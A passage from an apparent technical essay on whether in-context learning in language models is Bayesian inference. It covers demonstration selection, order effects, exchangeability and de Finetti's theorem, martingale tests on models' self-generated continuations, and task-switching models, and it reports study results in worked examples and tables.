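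In the capitals example, the demonstrations are independent once we know the task. The formula also requires them to be independent when we don't, which is generally false because seeing one capital makes another more likely. With equal priors, "Turkey: Ankara" gives the capital task a posterior of 0.947. For two such examples, the formula gives 0.947²/0.5 = 1.79, which can't be a probability. The formula leaves out a final division by the total over all tasks. With two tasks, this omission doesn't change which examples rank highest. With the three tasks in the table above, the method would choose Ankara and Ottawa. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some examples may work well together without being the best individually, but they accept the simplification because a full search would take too much computation.

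An example's score also depends on which other tasks it is compared against. For SST-2, the film-review dataset, these included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two sentences mean the same thing. A high score therefore shows that an example looks more like sentiment classification than like those tasks. The example may not help distinguish sentiment classification from a more similar task, such as sorting reviews by length.

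### How well the chosen examples worked

Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, to choose four examples for each of eight classification datasets. They then gave the same four examples to eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. For comparison, they used random examples and, for each query, the four most similar to it. These are the accuracies averaged over the eight models:

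| Dataset | Random | Similar to the query | Chosen with concept tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 77.6 | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| FPB (financial news) | 54.1 | 55.9 | 62.4 |
| COLA (grammaticality) | 55.3 | 53.5 | 66.1 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 59.7 | 54.9 | 63.1 |
| EmoC (emotion in dialogue) | 38.8 | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| EmoS (emotion in tweets) | 32.6 | 35.6 | 39.1 |
| ETHOS (hate speech, sexual orientation) | 70.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
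| ETHOS (hate speech, religion) | 74.0 | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| Average | 57.9 | 61.4 | 65.0 |

The reported average relative gain over random choice is 12.5%. Some of this gain may have little to do with identifying the task. On COLA, five of the eight models scored between 68.9% and 69.1% with the chosen examples, although the largest of the five has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that they were labeling nearly every sentence acceptable. The hate-speech scores show similar signs. Without these three datasets, the chosen examples still beat random ones by 6 points, so the method does seem to work.

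A control experiment suggests that the concept tokens carry information about the task. When Wang and colleagues scored the candidates with random tokens from the ordinary vocabulary, GPT-2 large averaged 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for randomly chosen examples and 64.8% for examples chosen with the learned tokens. The advantage also disappeared when they gave the chosen examples random labels.

The examples also helped models from other developers, but less. The average gain was 6.9 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, 3.9 for GPT-J, 1.9 for OPT and 1.2 for LLaMA. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-3's larger gain to training data similar to GPT-2's. That explanation fits the Bayesian account, in which a model's prior and likelihoods come from its training text.

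On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, ChatGPT scored 76.5% with random examples, 78.1% with similar ones and 81.2% with four that Llama 2 7B had selected. The test had only 200 questions, so a single score near 80% has a standard error of about three points, and much of the difference could be due to chance. The three Llama 2 models in the same test also scored 4 to 8 points higher with the selected examples than with random ones.

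The concept tokens can replace the demonstrations. With the tokens before the query and no examples, GPT-2 large scored 92.6% on DBpedia, compared with 56.5% with the four chosen examples. In the theory, this gap comes from the uncertainty about the task that remains after four examples. But the tokens were trained on up to 16,384 labelled examples, so they could have improved the model's performance as well as identifying the task.

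Training can also put unwanted information into the tokens. Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, applied the method to records about people. They suspected that if one group had most of the favourable outcomes, the tokens would encode that pattern and the method would select demonstrations that reinforced it. They added artificial records in which group and outcome were unrelated, and the resulting demonstrations led to fairer predictions than those chosen by several other methods.

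Wang and colleagues also claim that the order of well-chosen examples hardly matters. Using GPT-2 large, they compared the original order with the one that gave the concept tokens the highest probability. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the original order and 64.8% for the other. Nearly all of the difference came from one dataset, EmoC, where the scores were 38.2% and 48.4% and varied widely between runs. This is weak evidence for the general claim because it covers only two orders. On four of the datasets, the results for both are identical to the last decimal, which may mean that the search often kept the original order.

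Wang and colleagues' transfer results are more persuasive. The examples they chose helped a range of models, whereas Lu and colleagues had found that an order that suits one model may fail with another. Wang and colleagues suspect that the content of the examples carries the information about the task, and that the effect of order mostly reflects the peculiarities of a particular model.

### Examples that resemble the query

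If demonstrations only identify the task, one fixed set should work for every query, apart from small adjustments like the one for Australia. The main competing view is that examples help when they resemble the query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* They used a separate language model to convert every question into a vector, then selected the training examples whose vectors were closest to the query's. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 46% with the ten closest examples and 31% with the ten farthest.

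On the full test set, GPT-3 scored 28.6% with 64 random examples and 41.6% with the 64 closest to each test question. This 13-point gain is hard to explain as better identification of the task, because any 64 pairs of factual questions and answers should show that the task is to answer factual questions.

The individual cases suggest two reasons. The first is that demonstrations can supply a fact. When asked "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", GPT-3 answered "Athens" with random examples, but correctly answered "Olympia" with the closest examples, one of which mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. The second is that demonstrations can identify a narrower task than answering factual questions. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 named a library with random examples. It named Melvil Dewey with the closest examples, which included "Where did the name jack russell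 come from?", with a clergyman as the answer.

GPT-3 did more than copy answers from the closest examples. Copying the closest example's answer would have scored 24.0% on Natural Questions. On IMDB film reviews, a majority vote among the closest examples' labels did no better than guessing, while GPT-3 scored 92.0% with the same examples in its prompt.

Language models seem to have some mechanism for using similar examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the weights of GPT-2 and trained only new input and output layers on a task where each label had to match that of the most similar earlier input. GPT-2 learned the task almost perfectly, and some of its attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the prompt, picked out the label of the nearest input. A randomly initialized network of the same size stayed close to chance, so GPT-2 must have learned this mechanism from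 ordinary text.

Similar examples might also help GPT-3 recall facts it already knows, and a test on factual questions can't rule this out. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out that scores on standard few-shot benchmarks reflect both a model's prior knowledge and its ability to learn from demonstrations. They instead use ICLEval, which replaces facts with meaningless strings so that the model can get the answer only from the demonstrations. Comparing similar and random examples on a benchmark like this would show whether similarity still helps when the model has no relevant facts to recall.

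A defender of the latent-task account can reply that the latent variable includes the topic and style of question, so "questions about Greek gods" is its own task. Similar examples would then be evidence for the right narrow task. This reply is reasonable, but the defender must then give up the prediction that one fixed set of examples should work for every query.

### Fixed, similar and diverse sets

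In Wang and colleagues' classification experiments, a fixed set of four chosen examples beat the four examples most similar to each query on six of the eight datasets. Similar examples did better on both hate-speech datasets. On DBpedia, they did worse than random ones, perhaps because a query's closest neighbours tend to share a label and so show the model too few of the fourteen labels. The comparison is not quite even, since choosing the fixed set required training on many labelled examples and similarity search did not.

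*Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) compares selection methods on Gemma-2 2B. Similar examples did better than diverse or random ones on Subj, a subjectivity test. With five examples, the scores were 91.5 for similar examples, 84.2 for diverse ones and 68.0 for random ones. With ten, they were 86.2, 85.6 and 50.3. On COLA with ten examples, diverse sets scored slightly higher than similar ones, at 71.5 to 69.8.

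The case for diverse examples is much the same as the case for adding Amsterdam to Ankara. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method by Gupta and colleagues that selects examples as a set, so that together they cover the reasoning a query needs. The method uses a *submodular* score, which means that an example adds less to the score when the set already covers what it offers. Repeatedly adding the example that raises the score most therefore produces a good set without comparing every possible set.

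*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that such methods measure only surface diversity and ignore what the model already knows. In the capitals example, "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Egypt: Cairo" come from three continents, but none of them helps rule out the largest-city task.

Choosing examples by similarity helps less as prompts get longer. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, finds that similar examples beat random ones at almost every prompt length, but that the gap narrows from about 32 examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same with two Gemini models and up to 200 examples. On TREC, which has fifty types of question, similarity search gained almost nothing after the first 50 examples, while random selection kept improving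 but had not caught up at 200. On the other three datasets, random selection came close to similarity search.

The latent-task account predicts a shrinking gap, but so does the rival view, because a set of similar examples has to include less similar ones as it grows, and a large random set will contain some close matches by chance.

Golchin and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They used the same large set of examples for every query and added the 20 examples most similar to that query. They chose the fixed set either at random or by clustering the test inputs and taking the examples nearest each cluster's centre, which made the set diverse. These mixed prompts matched or beat the best single method. They also took as little as a tenth of the computation required when every example is chosen afresh, because the model can reuse its computations for the fixed set. The result makes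 sense if a fixed set is enough to identify the task and a few similar examples supply whatever else the query needs, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

### Correct examples that do harm

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 film-review examples and replaced some of them with edited versions. An edit might change "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling the film wonderful, and the label changed from positive to negative to match. Every example was still correctly labeled, and every prompt included an instruction to do sentiment analysis. With all 32 examples replaced, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so a failure to identify the task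 does not fully explain the drop.

A likely explanation is that the edited examples were evidence for a rival rule. "Wonderful" with the label "negative" fits the sentiment task, because of the "can't", but it also fits a rule that reverses the apparent sentiment of a review. Qiu and colleagues suggest something similar, that the models took the reversal to be part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews. If so, a few unedited examples should be enough to rule out the reversal. Llama 2 7B still scored 94.7% when half the examples were unedited, but only 72.9% when four of the 32 were. If each of those four had carried as much evidence as "Turkey: Ankara", together they would have multiplied the odds against reversal by 18⁴, or about 105,000. As in the experiments of Si and colleagues, the model seems to have learned far less from each example than the two-task calculation assumes.

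The edited reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. When Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises, these models also lost less than two points on hard logic problems, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about six.

Larger models can benefit from examples of the wrong task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, gave Gemma 3 models examples from one reasoning dataset and queries from another. Compared with giving no examples, adding examples from ProofWriter, a set of deductive proofs, selected by shared words, lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logical-deduction puzzles by 19.3 points but raised the 27-billion-parameter model's by 9.3 points. The larger model's gain is hard to explain if demonstrations only identify the task, unless both datasets count as one broad task,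 such as careful step-by-step deduction. Because the baseline had no examples, showing the larger model how to set out its reasoning may have been enough to produce the gain.

### Too many examples

If an exact Bayesian's assumptions are correct, more examples of the right task can't make its predictions worse on average. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025), however, more examples made some language models perform worse. The models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a system should do, and non-functional ones, such as speed or security. The prompts contained up to 160 examples, selected for the distinctive words they shared with the query. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept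 improving.

Lin and Lee's model doesn't explain this decline. It predicts that accuracy falls early, when a few examples point to the wrong familiar task, and recovers as examples accumulate, whereas these models improved first and got worse later. Selection by similarity explains part of the pattern, since each added example resembles the query less than the ones before it, so the gains shrink. It doesn't explain the losses unless the weaker matches make the predictions worse.

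Difficulty with long prompts is a more likely cause, at least in the smallest model. With more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B either called every requirement functional or guessed at random. But Bertsch and colleagues found that models kept benefiting from hundreds of examples on classification tasks with many labels, where 20 examples can't cover every label.

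## Why an exact Bayesian would ignore order

As the capitals example showed, a Bayesian calculation that treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one task ignores their order. The converse is very nearly true. By a theorem that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930, a predictor that gives a sequence the same probability in every order is, in effect, doing a calculation of this kind.

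### Exchangeable coin tosses

Imagine a statistician who knows nothing about a coin's bias and gives every possible bias the same prior probability. After h heads in n tosses, their probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule as for the urns with one imaginary ball of each colour. Two heads and a tail can come up in three orders:

- heads, heads, tails: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
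- heads, tails, heads: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12
- tails, heads, heads: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

The factors depend on the order of the tosses, but their product is the same for every order, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. They would be independent only for someone who already knew the coin's bias.

De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence has a hidden quantity, with a probability distribution over its possible values, such that the items are independent draws from one distribution once that value is fixed. For the coin, the hidden quantity is the long-run share of heads, and the distribution over it is the prior. A predictor that treats its data as exchangeable is therefore Bayesian, even if nobody gave it a prior.

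The hidden quantity in the theorem need not be a simple task like "name the capital". *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) points out that if there are only finitely many possible input-output pairs, the hidden quantity can be a long table with the probability of each pair. An exchangeable language model would have such a table implicitly.

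The sequence also needs to be endless for this result to hold. If you shuffle one red card and one black card and deal both, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no hidden quantity makes these draws independent with the same distribution, since such draws would sometimes give two cards of the same colour.

In a few-shot prompt, the items are whole demonstrations. Shuffling the individual words can change the prompt's meaning.

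### The argument from order effects

We can now state the case against the simple Bayesian account exactly:

1. Given the task, the demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The language model's prediction for the query is the posterior predictive under that assumption.
3. Therefore, reordering the demonstrations cannot change the prediction.

Reordering does change the predictions of real models, so at least one of the premises is false, whatever the prior.

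Someone who rejects the first premise thinks order carries information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* acknowledges that if the examples aren't independent given the task, its proof of order-invariance may fail and a model that reads them as a sequence may do better. Such a model could still be an exact Bayesian with a different likelihood, such as one that allows the task to change partway through the prompt.

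Strictly speaking, Xie and colleagues reject the first premise too, because the demonstrations in their theory are not quite independent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that the theory's other assumptions bring its likelihood close to that of a model with independent demonstrations. The theory therefore allows for some order effects but does not predict their size.

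Whether the first premise is true depends on where the examples come from. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests models fine-tuned on psychology experiments to predict what a participant will choose next. The researchers put each participant's earlier trials in 50 random orders. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three objects, the predictions hardly changed, which is correct because the order of the trials carried no information. When the task was to choose between payments at different times, the predictions did depend on the order. This is also reasonable, because the experiment based each offer on the participant's previous answer. (Shuffling these trials also produces sequences that the experiment could never have generated, so the models may partly be reacting to their oddness.)

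The first premise is much harder to reject when a researcher has drawn the demonstrations at random from a dataset, as in most studies of order sensitivity. Order effects could then mean that the model makes the wrong assumptions about how its examples arose, perhaps because order usually matters in its training text. They could also mean that the second premise is false and the model only approximates the posterior predictive. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) takes this second view, arguing that order effects rule out an exact match but that a model's log loss can still be close to the Bayesian value.

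A model can read examples one after another without being sensitive to their order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a transformer trained for Bayesian prediction on logistic regression, in which the model predicts one of two labels from numerical inputs. The transformer's design doesn't guarantee that it ignores order, but putting the same 20 examples in ten different orders barely changed its predictions, which also stayed close to those of the exact Bayesian calculation. A transformer can thus learn to ignore order from suitable data, at least on a small problem.

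### The martingale property

Besides shuffling the prompt, one can test for exchangeability by letting a model add to its own data and checking whether its predictions drift.

Suppose a model has seen "France: Paris" and "Turkey: Ankara", and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.87. We now ask it to make up an answer for Canada, add that answer to the prompt as a third demonstration, and ask about Australia again. With the likelihoods used throughout, the two-task calculation gives:

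| Invented answer for Canada | Probability of inventing it | Probability of "Canberra" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Toronto | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| another city | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is again 0.87. Any single invented answer can change the prediction, but the average prediction stays the same. This is the *martingale property*, which means that the present prediction equals the average of the later predictions after the model has sampled more data from itself. This makes sense because the model's own samples give it no new information about the world.

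The property follows from exchangeability in two steps. If the next two items are exchangeable, then a given outcome z must be as likely for the second as for the first. And the probability of z for the second item is an average over everything the first might turn out to be:

P(next = z | data) = Σ P(next = y | data) × P(one after = z | data, y), summed over the possible values of y.

The same reasoning applies to items further ahead. When each item pairs an input with an output, as in the Canada example, it applies to the output for a given input.

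The reverse does not hold, because a predictor can have the martingale property and still be sensitive to order. Consider three rules for predicting coin tosses:

| Rule for the probability of heads | Ignores the order of past tosses | Has the martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| (h + 1)/(n + 2) | yes | yes |
| Start at 0.5, then average the last prediction with the last toss (heads = 1, tails = 0) | no | yes |
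| 0.5 for the first toss, 0.6 for the second, 0.7 for the third, whatever comes up | yes | no |

The second rule gives heads a probability of 0.375 after heads then tails, but 0.625 after tails then heads. It still has the martingale property. From 0.5, for example, it is equally likely to move to 0.75 or 0.25, which average 0.5. So a model with a strong bias toward recent answers, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, could pass the martingale test.

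The third rule ignores the order of past tosses, but the sequences it generates are not exchangeable, because it makes tails then heads more likely than heads then tails. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a theorem by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini that gives all the conditions a prediction rule must meet to produce exchangeable data. Ignoring the order of past data is only one of them, so a model could pass every shuffling test and still not be Bayesian in the required sense.

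### Letting language models continue their own data

Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company uses a language model to fill in the remaining 50 outcomes, repeats this many times, and decides from the average result whether to continue. If the model lacks the martingale property, the generated outcomes will shift the estimate even though they contain no new evidence.

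They tested this with three kinds of artificial data:

- tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1;
- patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one have a certain disease.

The data were independent and identically distributed, and the models were told this in the prompt. The first premise therefore held, which makes the result easier to interpret than an ordinary order effect. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4.

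For the coin and the Gaussian, each model saw a list of 20, 50 or 100 observations and continued it, usually 200 times, with each continuation either half or twice as long as the original list. Falck and colleagues shuffled the original observations before each continuation, so no single unlucky order could explain a drift. They then measured whether the average differed between the first and second halves of the continuation, and whether a value predicted the next value better than it predicted later ones. For an exchangeable model, both differences should be zero apart from chance. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

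After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range for the next 25. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins, and the smaller GPT-3 also did badly. Violations were more common when the continuation was 100 tosses long. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued 100 tosses for another 1,000, the share of 1s tended to rise gradually.

The models did worse on the Gaussian data. With 100 observations around a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property within the next 50. With a mean of 0, they often passed over the same distance. GPT-3.5 failed because the variance of its generated numbers was 0.71, while a Bayesian who accepts that the true variance is 1 should produce a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. These numbers are harder for a language model than coin tosses, since each takes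 several tokens to write. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the Bayesian range.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. They estimated a fair coin's bias from each continuation and measured the spread of the estimates. For an ordinary Bayesian model, the spread after n tosses is proportional to 1/√n, so going from 20 tosses to 100 should divide it by about 2.2. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also too certain after only a few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't quite match it.

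GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with further training on instructions, generally did worst. This fits other evidence that such training makes a model's probabilities less reliable, but two models are a small sample. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar coin and patient data improved its results, though it still failed some of the tests. This is roughly what you'd expect if these models only approximate a Bayesian calculation and their training did little to reward precision.

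### Which Bayesian models this rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The scope of this conclusion depends on which of their results one considers.

A real violation of the martingale property rules out every Bayesian model that treats the data as exchangeable, whatever its prior. Falck and colleagues used a model with a particular prior to calculate the range they allowed for chance, but the choice of prior has little effect after 50 tosses. Replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favors few 1s moved the limits of that range by only about 0.0001.

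The result about shrinking uncertainty depends more on the prior. Ordinary Bayesian models all approach the 1/√n rate because the data eventually outweigh any smooth prior that doesn't exclude the truth. A very strong prior could behave differently. If GPT-3.5 had started out nearly certain that the coin was fair, for example, that would explain why it was too certain after a few tosses. But it would then have stayed too certain after many tosses, and its estimates were actually spread too widely by then. This informal argument from Falck and colleagues is a good one, though it doesn't cover every conceivable prior.

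A Bayesian could still assign some probability to the data not being exchangeable. Documents change subject, and a model trained on them might reasonably give some probability to a long list of coin tosses turning into something else. Falck and colleagues consider a version of this in which a model has a small chance of going astray at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model will go astray at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. They therefore kept most continuations short and discarded the most extreme ones.

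For few-shot prompting, the failures on long continuations therefore matter least, because a user normally wants only one answer. The failures on short runs of Gaussian data and patient records are harder to dismiss, because the model had been told that the data were independent and failed before it had generated much of its own text.

### Does the drift settle down?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked whether the same problem arises when language models answer questions. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and sampled a series of answers from it, showing it its earlier answers each time. Since there were only four or five options, they could read each option's exact probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

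With Llama 3.1 8B on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to "burn-in", the time a simulation needs to reach its normal state. To reduce the drift, they asked the plain question several times in separate conversations and put those "seed" answers at the start of the list. They also tried fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Both methods worked for Llama and OLMo 3 7B, on CommonsenseQA and two other sets of questions, and combining them worked best.

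So the violations may be largely temporary, at least for this kind of task. It is less clear whether the settled state is coherent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with A or B, and then repeats its previous answer with probability 0.9. Averaged over many lists, A has a probability of 0.5 at every position, so the average is stable. But after the model has written an A, it gives A a probability of 0.9 for the next answer and 0.82 for the one after that, while the martingale property requires these to be equal.

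Kim and colleagues partly address this with a stricter measure that compares predictions for nearer and more distant answers after a particular list of earlier answers. Drift on this measure also fell with seeds and fine-tuning. But they drew these lists only from the five most likely of each length, so a model could still be incoherent after a less typical one.

Another problem is that the prompt told Llama to sample each answer independently from its probabilities and not to condition on its previous answers. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would make constant predictions and pass any martingale test by ignoring the new data, whereas a Bayesian who is unsure of the task passes because its updates in different directions cancel out. The stable stretch might therefore show that the model eventually learns to follow the instructions.

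The accuracy figures also make it hard to regard the settled probabilities as what the model "really" thinks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC (science questions) | TinyMMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the plain question | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| List of answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
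| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Without seeds, the model settled on much worse answers than it gives when simply asked. Kim and colleagues argue that seeds speed up the process without changing where it ends up on average. That would be true if the seeds came from the same distribution as the answers they replace. But the seeds came from the plain question and the other answers from the long list prompt, and a 28-point difference in accuracy on CommonsenseQA shows the two end up in different places.

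A self-consistent model can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. On TinyMMLU, using five seeds cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 points for the plain question to 13, but on CommonsenseQA it raised the gap from 11 to 20. Adding fine-tuning brought the CommonsenseQA gap down to 7.

Kim and colleagues' main tests didn't use few-shot demonstrations or involve any shuffling, so they aren't direct evidence about order effects. But they do weaken the case for generalizing Falck and colleagues' results to every use of a language model.

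### Reading uncertainty from continuations

If a model has the martingale property, we can measure its uncertainty about a hidden task without specifying what the task is.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye, Yang et al., 2024) builds on de Finetti's view that uncertainty about a hidden quantity is uncertainty about data one hasn't seen yet. Suppose a coin has come up heads in seven of ten tosses. The statistician with the uniform prior can simulate thousands more tosses, note the share of heads, and start again from the original ten. The shares will vary between simulations, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which are also the mean and standard deviation of the posterior for the coin's bias. The method needs only a rule for predicting the next toss, and a language model provides such a rule.

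Ye and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. They tried several ways of making the models ignore order, including shuffling the training examples and penalizing any difference between predictions one step and two steps ahead, much as Kim and colleagues later did in fine-tuning. Changing the architecture worked best. They then generated continuations from the resulting model, fitted a line to each, and compared the spread of the fitted lines with the true posterior.

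The match depended heavily on the training data. These are the KL divergences between the two, where zero would be a perfect match:

| Length of training sequences | One input number | Eight input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.65 | 12.61 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 6.19 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Even with a design that favours exchangeability, the model therefore has to be trained on sequences long enough for it to learn how quickly its uncertainty should shrink. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that de Finetti's theorem requires infinite sequences, while their model can be exchangeable only over finite ones. They also say they haven't worked out how much error this adds.

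Jesson and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary language models to estimate how often they hallucinate. In one example, Llama 2 7B mislabeled a news story about canoeists in 6 of 24 sampled answers. To estimate such a rate without knowing the right answer, they had the model generate more examples and add them to the prompt, using the longer list as a stand-in for the task. They then checked whether the model's answers to the original prompt were improbable given the longer one. Many of these answers will be improbable if the model was uncertain about the task.

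They concede that the central premise, that the language model approximates the posterior predictive, "must be assumed". They reply to Falck and colleagues that those tests are very strict, and that the Bayesian view can be useful even where it isn't exactly true. Their estimates did track the models' actual error rates.

A follow-up, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024), applies the same approach to whole tasks. It compares how well a model predicts real held-out examples with how well it predicts examples it has generated. If it predicts the real ones much worse, the model is probably unsuited to the task. With only ten generated examples per continuation, this comparison did better than chance at separating two tasks that Llama 2 7B does well (film reviews and news topics) from two on which it is close to guessing.

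These successes are evidence that a model's continuations contain information about its uncertainty, but a model that was only roughly Bayesian, or not Bayesian at all, could also produce them. The methods use continuations of only ten invented examples, and the assumption is safest at short lengths, since Falck and colleagues found that most models behaved well on short continuations of coin tosses.

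*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* reduces sensitivity to order more directly, by averaging a model's predictions over several random orders of the same examples. Shuffling the examples would not affect an average over every possible order, and an average over a sample of orders comes close. On a logistic regression problem, averaging also made the predictions change less when the researchers added imagined data, as a Bayesian's should. However, the model must read the prompt once for each order, and the result is a property of the averaging procedure, not of the model itself.

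## When the order of examples is itself evidence

Some lists make sense in only one order:

```
apples: 1
pears: 2
plums: 3
figs:
```

The next answer should be 4. If "plums: 3" came first, the next answer could be 3 or 4, and a careful statistician would be less sure too. Because the outputs depend on position, a good Bayesian has to take order into account.

Few-shot demonstrations are rarely numbered, but their order may still be evidence about the task. Exact Bayesian inference ignores order only if it assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, and the documents a language model is trained on give little support for that assumption. Articles change subject, textbooks put easy problems before hard ones, and lists group related items together. A Bayesian model that has learned these patterns should make different predictions when the examples are reordered. This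 could explain the order effects in real models, but only if those models respond to order in the way their training text would justify.

### A task that can change partway through

The simplest model of this kind keeps the familiar tasks but lets one replace another. Suppose a geography quiz asks about either capitals or largest cities, with equal probability at the start. After each answer, there is a 10% chance that it switches to the other task. The demonstration "Turkey: Ankara" has a probability of 0.8 under the capital task and 0.2 under the largest-city task, and for "Canada: Toronto" these figures are reversed. If "Turkey: Ankara" comes first, the calculation has four steps:

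1. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for capitals and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for largest cities, so the probability of capitals rises to 0.80.
2. The quiz may now switch. The probability that the next question is about capitals is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. "Canada: Toronto" favours largest cities. The products are 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 and 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.208, so the probability of capitals falls to 0.148/0.356, or 0.416.
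4. The quiz may switch again before the query, which gives 0.416 × 0.9 + 0.584 × 0.1, or about 0.43.

With "Turkey: Ankara" last, the same steps give 0.57. Without switching, steps 2 and 4 disappear, and the result is 0.50 in both orders.

Each possible switch pulls the probability back toward one half. If the chance of a switch is s, the distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, which is 0.8 here. The older demonstration goes through this shrinking twice and the newer one only once, so the newer one has more influence. The size of the effect depends on s:

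| Chance of a switch | Probability of capitals, Ankara first | Probability of capitals, Ankara last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 50%, the current task says nothing about the next one, so neither example is of any use.

The main testable prediction is that recent examples should weigh more. A second is that ambiguous examples should weaken the evidence before them, because each one gives the quiz another chance to switch tasks. The probability of capitals at the query is 0.74 after "Turkey: Ankara" alone, but only 0.53 after nine more examples like "France: Paris", which fit both tasks. A third prediction is that confidence should have a ceiling. The probability of capitals at the query never exceeds 0.87, however many examples like "Turkey: Ankara" the prompt contains.

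Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters less in classification prompts with 1,000 examples than in prompts with ten. A fixed 10% switch rate doesn't fit this finding, because the last few examples would dominate in both. A Bayesian learner that was unsure of the rate would fit better, since a thousand examples without a switch are strong evidence that switches are rare.

### How quickly models discount older evidence

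To see whether language models forget in this way, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave them sequences of 100 coin flips. The coin came up heads with probability 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the rest. They compared each model's predictions with those of a Bayesian whose old counts fade:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip was heads (otherwise + 0)

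tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip was tails (otherwise + 0)

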